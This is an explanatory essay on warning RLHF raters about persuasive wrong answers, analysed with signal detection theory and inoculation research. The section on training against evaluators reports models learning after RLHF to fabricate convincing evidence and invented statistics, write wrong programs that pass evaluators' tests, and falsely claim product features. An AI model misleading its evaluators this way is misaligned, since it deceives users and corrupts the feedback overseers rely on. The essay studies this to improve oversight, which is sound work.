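# Warning human raters about persuasive wrong answers: sharper judgment or general distrust

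## Why human raters approve persuasive wrong answers, and how a warning might help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters read an AI model's answers and mark which are good, and developers then train the model to give more answers like those. A well-known weakness of this method is that raters often approve wrong answers that are fluent, confident, detailed or full of citations. A persuasive wrong answer does more damage in training than in an ordinary conversation, because approving it makes the model more likely to give similar answers in future.

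One inexpensive remedy would be to warn raters before they start that they will see persuasive wrong answers, or to teach them how such answers persuade. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers since the early 1960s have tried to make people resistant to persuasion by giving them a weak dose of it in advance, a procedure they call inoculation. Raters might get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they might instead just become suspicious and mark down good answers along with bad, which would distort the training in a new way.

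### How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to one question and asking which is better, and use the results to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how raters would judge an answer and gives the prediction as a score. In the third step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take part only in the second step, so the third relies on the reward model's predictions of their judgments.

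A reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. In an invented example, A is a persuasive wrong answer, B is a plain correct one, and raters pick A 70% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices put A ahead by about 0.85. If the raters had only chosen at random now and then, B would still have scored higher, though by a smaller margin. But when most raters share a mistaken preference, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and the last step then trains the model to write more answers like it. The data doesn't show that this has happened. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that a preference label shows which answer a rater liked better but not why, so training can amplify whatever happens to accompany quality.

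RLHF is now one stage among several. Lambert also describes a newer stage that trains models on tasks with verifiable answers, while human preferences still dominate the stage that shapes style and other hard-to-quantify qualities. Raters therefore presumably matter most where no automatic check exists, which is also where a confident mistake is hard to catch.

### Confident wording and citations

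*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest early evidence that presentation sways raters. In its first experiment, crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

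In the second experiment, the researchers varied the model's tone by placing a hidden instruction before each request. In one version they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing the instruction, and the researchers checked a subset to estimate the true error rate. With no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones. Assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' estimate, but the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The crowdworkers' rate was more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

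The three researchers knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The hidden instruction also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the crowdworkers' count and the true count moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if tone had no influence. Even with no instruction about tone, raters missed most of the errors, so confident wording can be only part of the problem.

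A smaller result from the same work matters for any plan to make raters more suspicious. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question, and instructed raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked these answers as less factual, although their irrelevance did not change their facts. A bad first impression affected a judgment it should not have, much as a good one does when an answer sounds confident.

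Citations have a less uniform effect. *Search Arena* (2025), which analyzes users' votes between answers from AI models with web search, reports that answers with more citations tended to win. Citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's chances (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant ones raised them almost as much (0.27). The number of citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes the number of citations as almost decisive in votes on literature reviews.

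Other groups of voters look more careful. *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a platform for questions about the scientific literature clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges favoured fewer but more varied citations and penalised answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. Raters can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a real source to discover that it doesn't support the sentence citing it. This evidence all comes from votes, and answers with many citations may differ from others in ways the voters rightly valued. Still, it suggests that the bias depends a good deal on who is judging, and perhaps that raters can learn to resist it.

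### Training against people who cannot check

If raters have such weaknesses, training could in principle teach a model to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing a model before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments against them.

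The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the reading task, who had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers ran the reading task with two different reward models, one trained on judgments of similar question-and-argument pairs and the other on general preferences from a public site for comparing chatbots. In all three set-ups, people approved more of the model's output after RLHF, but the output was barely more correct.

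| Set-up in Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

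The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's output changed. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing, including invented statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The later programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Reminding these evaluators to try harder would probably not have helped much.

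The result needs a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward correct answers, so training could only improve persuasion. When they reran the set-up with the general reward model, supplying the full passages and using a newer model that could process them, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the misleading pattern disappeared.

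Chandna and colleagues' rerun covered one of the three set-ups, did not repeat the human study, and changed several things at once. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators cannot read everything either. That reply has some merit, because a person with three minutes to read a long passage is in a somewhat similar position to a reward model with no passage. Even so, the experiment shows only what can happen when training rewards a model for satisfying a judge who cannot check its answers, not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real, but think the reported effects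 are probably much inflated.

Later work supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how large its effect is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant trained for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After RLHF, the model's statements depended less on its internal estimates of the truth, which had not worsened to the same degree.

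People still often take confident wording at face value. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard geography question and let them choose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. On a separate set of exam questions, about 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were wrong. Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and neither involved paid raters, so it remains uncertain how badly raters misjudge the best models of 2026.

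### Inoculation against persuasion

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to weakened arguments might build resistance to persuasion, much as a vaccine containing a weakened germ builds resistance to disease. He exposed people to weakened arguments against something they already believed. According to Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, these people gave way less to a later strong attack on the belief than people who had read only supporting statements or had received no preparation.

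The theory attributes this to threat and advance refutation. Threat is the realisation that a belief is open to attack and that an attack may be coming. Advance refutation means that the person sees or works out the answer to a hostile argument before meeting it at full strength. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes using the theory to teach people about AI errors, and infers that merely telling students that AI models make things up will do little, because it resembles McGuire's supporting statements. The comparison seems slightly off, because such a statement does contain a threat but lacks the refutation. The practical conclusion is much the same, though Komissarov offers it as a hypothesis and has no controlled test of it with AI answers.

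McGuire's procedure protects one belief at a time. A person who has rehearsed replies to an attack on toothbrushing is ready for that attack. This is of little use to a rater, who may judge an answer about tax law and then one about beetles. The rater's employer also cannot refute wrong answers in advance without already knowing which ones are wrong. More recent work on false news, known as prebunking, instead teaches people to recognise a technique, such as a false choice between two options, whatever the topic. For raters, the techniques would include invented statistics and citations that do not support the sentences they are attached to.

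Researchers also distinguish passive inoculation, in which people read or watch a refutation, from active inoculation, in which they produce one or, as in some false-news games, practise the manipulation themselves. Komissarov and others expect the active kind to work better. Szabó and colleagues tested something close to this with 61 participants, who each prepared differently for four topics, such as dental hygiene and binge drinking. For one topic they read an essay supporting the truth, for another they wrote their own refutations of four misconceptions, for a third they answered a chatbot that argued for the misconceptions and pushed them to respond, and for the last they had no preparation. They then read a persuasive essay against the truth and rated their certainty on a 15-point scale.

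Certainty fell by an average of 2.18 points with no preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after practice with the chatbot. In direct comparisons, only the difference between the chatbot and no preparation was statistically clear, and a model that allowed for differences between people and topics found no reliable benefit from any of the three kinds of preparation. Active practice with an opponent therefore looks promising but unproven.

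This is also hard to carry over to raters because, in experiments of this design, the belief is always true and the attack on it is always false. A participant could get a perfect score by distrusting every essay. A rater who did the same would be useless, because many of the answers raters see are correct.

### What raters hear now

Hosking and colleagues asked some crowdworkers to mark several types of error in answers, including problems with factuality, relevance and repetition, and others to give only an overall score. The instructions told those marking errors to judge each type separately and to "use Wikipedia or Google to check" the facts. Those giving only an overall score could apply "whatever criteria you think are important".

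Neither set of instructions mentions that a confident answer may be wrong, or that a citation may not support its claim. A third set, for people who rated how assertive and persuasive each answer was, doesn't caution them about persuasiveness either. The omission makes sense because a warning would have spoiled an experiment on the effect of tone, and a large AI company's guidelines may well go further. The advice to look things up was sound, but crowdworkers probably had too little time to follow it. They received 60 pence for checking a pair of answers and earned a median of just over £13 an hour. If that median held for this task, they spent under three minutes on each pair.

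Instructions do seem to affect ratings. The crowdworkers who had gone through the list of errors also gave each answer an overall score, and their scores reflected the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen the list. If a list of errors can shift what a rater attends to, a warning about style might too. But that shift wouldn't tell us whether the rater finds more real errors or only feels surer that they are there.

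### Four ways to prepare a rater

Suppose a rater is judging a model's answer to a user who asked which country first gave women the vote in national elections. The model's answer is Finland, in 1906, with no doubt expressed and two sources cited. The correct answer is New Zealand, in 1893. Both sources are genuine, but they report that Finland was the first country in Europe to give women the vote.

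The simplest way to prepare raters is to put a warning at the top of the task: "Some of the answers you are about to rate are wrong, including some that sound certain." This supplies only McGuire's threat. The rater may look harder at the answer about Finland but doesn't know where to look, and may mark it down just for sounding certain, then do the same to a correct answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) offers a loose parallel. Annotators with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more of an AI model's suggestions, and they also changed more suggestions that had been right. Nobody had warned these annotators, and more than half of those in the study skipped the survey on attitudes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

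A warning can be more precise if it gives an error rate, such as "In our last check, 30 out of 100 answers from this model to history questions were wrong." This tells the rater roughly how suspicious to be, which could restrain someone inclined to reject everything as well as someone inclined to approve everything. In psychological terms, it helps the rater set a criterion, meaning how much evidence to demand before calling an answer correct. It doesn't help with discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are correct, so the rater still has no way of knowing whether the answer about Finland is wrong.

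A lesson in persuasive techniques tries to provide that help. It might read: "A genuine source doesn't always support the sentence it follows. Often it supports a narrower claim. For example, an answer may say that a medicine is safe for everyone but cite a trial in healthy adults. Open the source, find the relevant sentence, and check that it covers everything the answer claims." The lesson has both of McGuire's ingredients, and because it teaches a technique, it need not mention Finland or voting. A rater who follows it will open one of the two sources and find the words "in Europe". But the lesson will help no more than the bare warning if the rater remembers only that citations can mislead.

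In practice with feedback, the rater judges each answer before learning whether it is correct. A rater who approved the training item about Finland would then read: "This answer is wrong. Both sources call Finland the first country in Europe. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893." Another item would be a correct answer with equally confident wording and just as many citations, and a rater who rejected it would read: "This answer is correct. The second source confirms it in the opening paragraph." Correct items are easy to leave out because the exercise is meant to catch errors. Without them, the rater would learn that confident answers with citations are wrong, a rule that would hold throughout training but fail in the real work. Practice is also likely to be the most expensive of the four, since someone with more time and knowledge than the rater must first establish which training answers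 are true.

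## Telling sharper judgment from general distrust

If raters approve fewer wrong answers after one of these preparations, that alone doesn't show that it worked. They may simply have become harder to please, in which case they will approve fewer correct answers too, without being any better at telling the two apart.

Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, but *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes many other uses. Hypnotised people sometimes recall more, but they also report more things that never happened, so hypnosis may improve memory or may only make people readier to report doubtful memories. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their standard for calling an item faulty has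 changed, not because they are less able to see faults. Instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent. A bare warning to raters is also a few sentences of advice before a judgment, so it may likewise make them less willing to accept answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

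### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that reading an answer gives a rater some amount of evidence that it is correct. Correct answers produce more evidence on average, but some look doubtful and some wrong answers look excellent, so the bell-shaped distributions of evidence for correct and wrong answers overlap. The rater approves every answer whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Making the criterion stricter doesn't change the overlap, whereas better discrimination reduces it.

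An experimenter can't see the evidence, only the approvals. Let H be the share of correct answers that the rater approves (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong answers that the rater approves (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a share into a distance in standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two formulas then give discrimination and the criterion:

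d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A rater with a d′ of 0 approves correct and wrong answers at the same rate. A rater with a d′ of 2 and no leaning toward approval or rejection approves 84% of the correct answers and 16% of the wrong ones. The rater is lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive.

The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models that oversee recommendations, treats a flaw as the signal, so a more negative c there means the overseer rejects more readily. The paper sets out two competing hypotheses about how a long record of careful-looking steps affects an overseer. The record might lower d′ by making errors harder to catch, or shift the criterion by giving the overseer more things to doubt, which would lead it to reject more correct work.

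In an example with invented numbers, an unwarned rater approves 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, d′ is 0.59 and c is about −0.55. A warning then raises the rater's criterion by 0.55 standard deviations and changes nothing else. The two z values fall to about 0.29 and −0.29, so the rater now approves about 62% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones.

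| Illustrative rater | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Stricter only | 62% | 38% | 23 points | 0.59 | 0 |
| Sharper | 80% | 38% | 42 points | 1.15 | −0.27 |

The stricter rater's d′ is exactly what it was before, although approvals of wrong answers have fallen by 22 points and the difference between the two approval rates has grown (the rates before rounding are 61.6% and 38.4%). The difference grows because a bell curve is tallest in the middle, so a moving cut-off removes more answers near the middle of a distribution than in its tail. If the criterion rises by the same amount again, the rates become 40% and 20%, and the difference returns to 20 points. The sharper rater rejects the same wrong answers as the stricter one but keeps the correct answers, so d′ nearly doubles.

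*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports rates like these for people judging an AI model's responses of different lengths. For medium-length responses, people accepted 81% of the correct ones and 46% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.98. For short responses, they accepted 75% of the wrong ones. Even if they accepted correct short responses as often as correct medium-length ones, their d′ was only about 0.2, which means they mostly agreed with the model whether or not it was right.

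### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a flawed measure of judgment because it depends on how many of the answers are correct. In the illustration, if 80% of the answers are correct, the unwarned rater is right on 72% of them (accepting 80% of the correct ones and rejecting 40% of the wrong ones), while the stricter rater is right on only 62%. If 20% of the answers are correct, the same change of criterion raises accuracy from 48% to 62%.

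| Share of answers that are correct | Unwarned | Stricter only | Sharper | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 62% | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 62% | 71% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 62% | 66% | 20% |

So the same warning, with the same effect on the rater, would look harmful in a test on a good model and helpful in a test on a bad one. The last column is more awkward for anyone who uses accuracy to manage raters, because when most answers are correct, someone who approves everything without reading scores higher than even the rater whose judgment has really improved.

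The stricter criterion can sometimes be useful. Suppose a developer wants to keep only the answers a rater approves, and 800 of 1,000 answers are correct. The unwarned rater approves 640 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, while the stricter rater approves 496 and 76. The share of wrong answers among those approved falls from about 16% to 13%, but the developer loses 144 correct answers to remove 44 wrong ones. A developer with answers to spare might accept that loss, but could get the same result without a warning by asking unwarned raters how sure they were and keeping only the answers they felt surest about.

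### Ratings on a scale

Many experiments ask for a rating, perhaps from 1 to 7, instead of a verdict. Researchers then often report the discernment gap, which is the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones. General distrust alone can change this gap, because people who become stricter don't usually lower all their ratings by the same amount.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example from Higham's career. He had taught in Canada, where the average essay got about 70%, and then moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch of British essays to bring the average down to about 62%, although his opinion of each essay had not changed.

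The three researchers then simulated people rating true and false news, and kept discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, constant at one standard deviation. When the simulated people used the whole seven-point scale and had no leaning either way, the discernment gap was 0.997. Stricter cut-offs alone raised it to 1.184. When they had no leaning but gave mostly 1s and 7s, it was 2.180. A warning that some answers are flatly wrong could plausibly make raters stricter, push their ratings towards the ends of the scale, or do both.

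AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three simulations. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. To calculate it, a researcher treats each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off for approval, plots H against F for every cut-off, and measures the area under the curve. Only the order of the ratings matters, not their size. If the two bell curves are equally wide, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a distance back into a share. In the illustration, the unwarned and the stricter rater both have an AUC of 0.66, and the sharper rater has 0.79.

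Real people have done worse than that. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read an AI model's answer to a question with its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Across three models, all now old, the participants' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. So those probabilities contained information about the models' errors that didn't reach the people reading the explanations.

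In a second experiment by the same team, longer explanations had almost the opposite effect of a warning. They made participants more confident that the answer was correct, but did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation). Measuring confidence alone would have made it look as if participants had learned something from the extra text.

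### Limits of these measures

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, applied signal detection theory to judgments of false news, using d′ to measure discrimination and c to measure the criterion. The formulas for both assume that the evidence for correct answers and for wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width. If it doesn't, a change in criterion can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose the standard deviation for correct answers is 1.5 times that for wrong ones. A lenient rater might approve 75% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.67. If only the criterion became stricter, the same rater might approve 50% and 16%, for a d′ of 1.0. An experimenter who had collected only verdicts would report a 50% gain in discrimination. Ratings on a scale are safer because they show how approval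 rates for correct and wrong answers change as the criterion changes.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), which used AUC to reanalyze five earlier studies of prebunking games, cautions that a change in measured bias doesn't have to mean that the criterion moved. A warning could make every answer seem less convincing without changing a rater's standards, and the approvals would be the same as if the rater had become stricter. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who only uses the ratings, but it could matter to someone writing the warning, since a rater who has decided to be stricter may respond to different advice than one who now finds every answer suspicious.

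Noise is the more practical problem. If a rater with the unwarned rates in the illustration judges 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, the standard error of d′ is about 0.43. The 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 1.43, too wide to distinguish the unwarned rater from the sharper one. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion about perception experiments, where telling whether people use one source of information or two may take at least 400 trials, or 50 from each of seven people. Small tests also produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add half an approval to each count of approvals and one item to each count of items. An evaluation of a warning therefore needs many raters. It also needs both correct and wrong answers, because H can't be calculated without correct ones.

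### When a warning can raise d′

A simple model shows what a warning about style would have to do. Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is a × content + b × style. Content is whatever the rater can tell about the answer's truth, style is the answer's polish and confidence, and a and b are the weights the rater gives them. Correct answers score μ higher on content than wrong ones on average, and content has a standard deviation of σ within each group. Style has a standard deviation of τ and is unrelated to correctness or content.

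Jones gives the rules for sums of this kind. The means add according to their weights, so the average impression of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by aμ. Style has the same average in both groups and cancels. The variances add according to the squares of the weights, which makes the variance of the impression a²σ² + b²τ². Since d′ is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation:

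d′ = aμ / √(a²σ² + b²τ²)

Style adds nothing to the numerator of d′ and only noise to the denominator, so a rater who gives it less weight discriminates better, up to a maximum d′ of μ/σ for a rater who ignores style. For example, let μ be 1.15 and let a, σ and τ all be 1. With a style weight of 1.68, d′ is 0.59, like that of the unwarned rater above. Halving the weight raises d′ to 0.88, and ignoring style raises it to 1.15. A warning could in principle produce all of the earlier improvement just by getting the rater to disregard style, without teaching anything about the subject matter.

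But the gain depends on τ. If every answer in the batch is equally polished, τ is 0, the style term drops out of the formula, and d′ is already at its maximum. Giving style less weight then lowers the rater's impression of every answer by the same amount, which is general distrust. Answers from a single well-trained model may come close to this case, because such models tend to write correct and incorrect answers in much the same style.

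The formula squares b, so the sign of b doesn't affect d′. A rater who used to reward polish with a weight of 1.68 and now punishes it with a weight of −1.68 has the same d′ as before, 0.59. A warning can therefore overcorrect. A useful warning would leave the rater neither liking nor disliking a confident tone, but it seems hard to write one that does exactly that.

A warning about style also cannot raise the ceiling. A rater who disregards the confident tone of the answer about Finland still has no particular reason to doubt it. Checking the cited source does improve the content half of the impression, by raising μ or lowering σ.

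Some evidence suggests that people struggle to weight cues sensibly without help. *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, describes experiments in which observers judged displays with three, six, nine or fifteen elements, some more informative than others. With three elements, observers gave somewhat more weight to the informative ones, though much less than ideal. With more than three, they weighted all the elements equally. AI answers are very different from visual displays, but they also present many cues at once, such as length, layout, tone and citations.

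The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues that varied explanation length nearly matches the formula's main assumption. The researchers had the models write versions of their explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and balanced these across questions so that the wording gave no clue to correctness. The participants' confidence followed the wording closely. Their AUC was 0.54 to 0.57, lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 in the first experiment, where the models had used their ordinary wording. The formula predicts a lower AUC when style varies more, though the two experiments had different participants and the explanations differed in other ways too.

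### When style and correctness are related

Training may break the assumption that style is unrelated to correctness. If a model learns to satisfy raters who can't check its work, its wrong answers could become more polished than its correct ones, because a wrong answer has more to gain from persuasion. Let δ be the average amount by which wrong answers exceed correct ones in style. The difference in means shrinks, and the formula becomes:

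d′ = (aμ − bδ) / √(a²σ² + b²τ²)

Style now biases the rater towards wrong answers as well as adding noise. With the same illustrative numbers and a δ of 0.5, a rater with a style weight of 1.68 has a d′ of 0.16, while a rater who ignores style has a d′ of 1.15. Reducing the weight raises d′ even if τ is 0. If bδ is larger than aμ, d′ is negative and the rater approves wrong answers more often than correct ones.

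Some suspicion of polish is justified in this situation because polish has become a sign of error. The best weight in the illustration is about −0.43, which gives a d′ of 1.25, slightly higher than ignoring style would give. A warning to distrust confident answers would then improve discrimination, not just shift the criterion.

Confident wording can also help raters tell whether an answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low-confidence answers. In these ratings, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations, though this was a selection from existing data and not a new experiment. If a model's wording matches its confidence, a rater trained to ignore tone loses some of that information, and one trained to punish confidence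 does worse. The right advice about style therefore depends on the model, and it may change each time the developer retrains it.

### What reaches the reward model

Raters in RLHF typically compare two answers. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a forced choice between items involves no criterion, because the person compares the items with each other rather than with a cut-off. A rater who has become equally suspicious of everything lowers both impressions by the same amount and still picks the same answer. In theory the share of correct choices equals the AUC, so the unwarned and the stricter rater in the illustration would both choose a correct answer over a wrong one 66% of the time. A reward model fitted to either rater's choices would be the same, so truly general distrust neither helps nor harms here.

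A real gain in discrimination does affect the reward. The sharper rater chooses the correct answer 79% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that fit these choices put a correct answer about 1.33 above a wrong one, compared with 0.67 for the unwarned rater's choices. The language model would then gain about twice as much reward by giving a correct answer instead of a wrong one.

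Distrust is a danger to pairwise training when it attaches to a feature that only some answers have. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three factors in how people judge news: sensitivity to the truth, an overall threshold for accepting claims, and a double standard, in which people more readily accept claims that fit their own views. A warning could create a similar double standard about tone, leading raters to demand more from a confident answer than from a hedged one.

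Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct answer deserves a score of 1.0 and a wrong one 0.2, and that warned raters subtract a fixed penalty of 1 from anything that sounds confident. Between two confident answers, the penalty cancels, so the correct one still leads by 0.8 and wins 69% of the time. But when a confident correct answer is compared with a hedged wrong one, the penalty applies only to the correct one. The scores are now 0 and 0.2, and the correct answer's chance of winning drops from 69% to 45%. An answer gains more by sounding unsure (1.0) than by being right (0.8). Training a language model on these scores would therefore reward it for adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer.

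*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes how a capable reward model should rank four kinds of answer, from best to worst: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong. Any fixed penalty on confidence breaks this order by placing the hedged correct answer above the direct correct one. In the illustration, a penalty above 0.8 also places the hedged wrong answer above the direct correct one. Getting all four in order requires a penalty that applies only to wrong answers, and a rater can apply that only by discriminating between wrong answers and correct ones.

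Warned raters would already be starting with a bias against hedging, though. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that all of them preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When a correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier reward model, whose average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the datasets that paper examined, human choices showed a dislike of hedges but no preference for emphatic certainty. A modest penalty on confidence might therefore cancel an existing bias instead of creating a new one, but only if it also applied to plain statements. If warned raters marked down only words like "definitely", the main advantage, that of plain statements over hedged ones, would remain.

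Attempts to correct a bias can overshoot, as happened with reward models and answer length. In tests by Fein and colleagues, an older reward model favoured long-winded answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favoured short answers so much that they scored concise wrong answers above longer correct ones. Those developers were specialists who could inspect the data. Raters who hear a warning can't inspect their own habits in the same way, so they are unlikely to correct themselves more precisely.

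A developer can also correct the reward model instead of changing how raters judge. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity that separates "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" from "The answer is", and removed it. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. The correction therefore worked better than a flat penalty, though it could only use information about the answers that was already in the reward model.

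Test pairs in which both answers sound confident can show whether raters have become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but not whether they now penalize confidence itself, because a fixed penalty would affect both answers equally. Detecting that penalty also requires pairs in which the correct answer is confident and the wrong one is hedged.

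## Games and general warnings against false news

Psychologists have tested inoculation most extensively on false news, asking tens of thousands of people to rate true and false items after some kind of preparation. Much of this research is on Bad News and Go Viral!, two free browser games that use active inoculation.

In Bad News, the player produces fake news and has to attract followers while staying credible. Over about 15 minutes, the player uses six techniques: impersonating people, writing emotionally, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. At each stage the player chooses which false story to post, and two meters show the effect on followers and credibility. The player earns a badge for each technique and loses if credibility falls to zero. Go Viral! takes about five minutes, deals only with COVID-19 and covers fearmongering,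 fake experts and conspiracy theories. Players handle false stories throughout both games, so they get little practice at recognising true ones.

To test the games, researchers typically had people rate the same news items before and after playing, on a seven-point scale of reliability (for Bad News) or manipulativeness (for Go Viral!). Most experiments had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. The researchers mainly looked for lower trust in the false items. In a 2020 experiment on Bad News, Basol and colleagues collected ratings of 18 false items and three true ones, but their paper didn't report the ratings for the true items. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of 42 studies, found that 31 reported how credible people thought false items were, but only 12 reported how well people told true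 from false.

### What the true items revealed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham went back to the ratings from five published studies, including the ratings of true items. They calculated AUC and a measure of bias that runs from −1 (lenient) to 1 (strict). Three of the experiments show the pattern:

| Group | People | AUC, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
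| Bad News, 2020 experiment | 96 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Tetris, 2020 experiment | 102 | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 experiment | 151 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Tetris, 2021 experiment | 235 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

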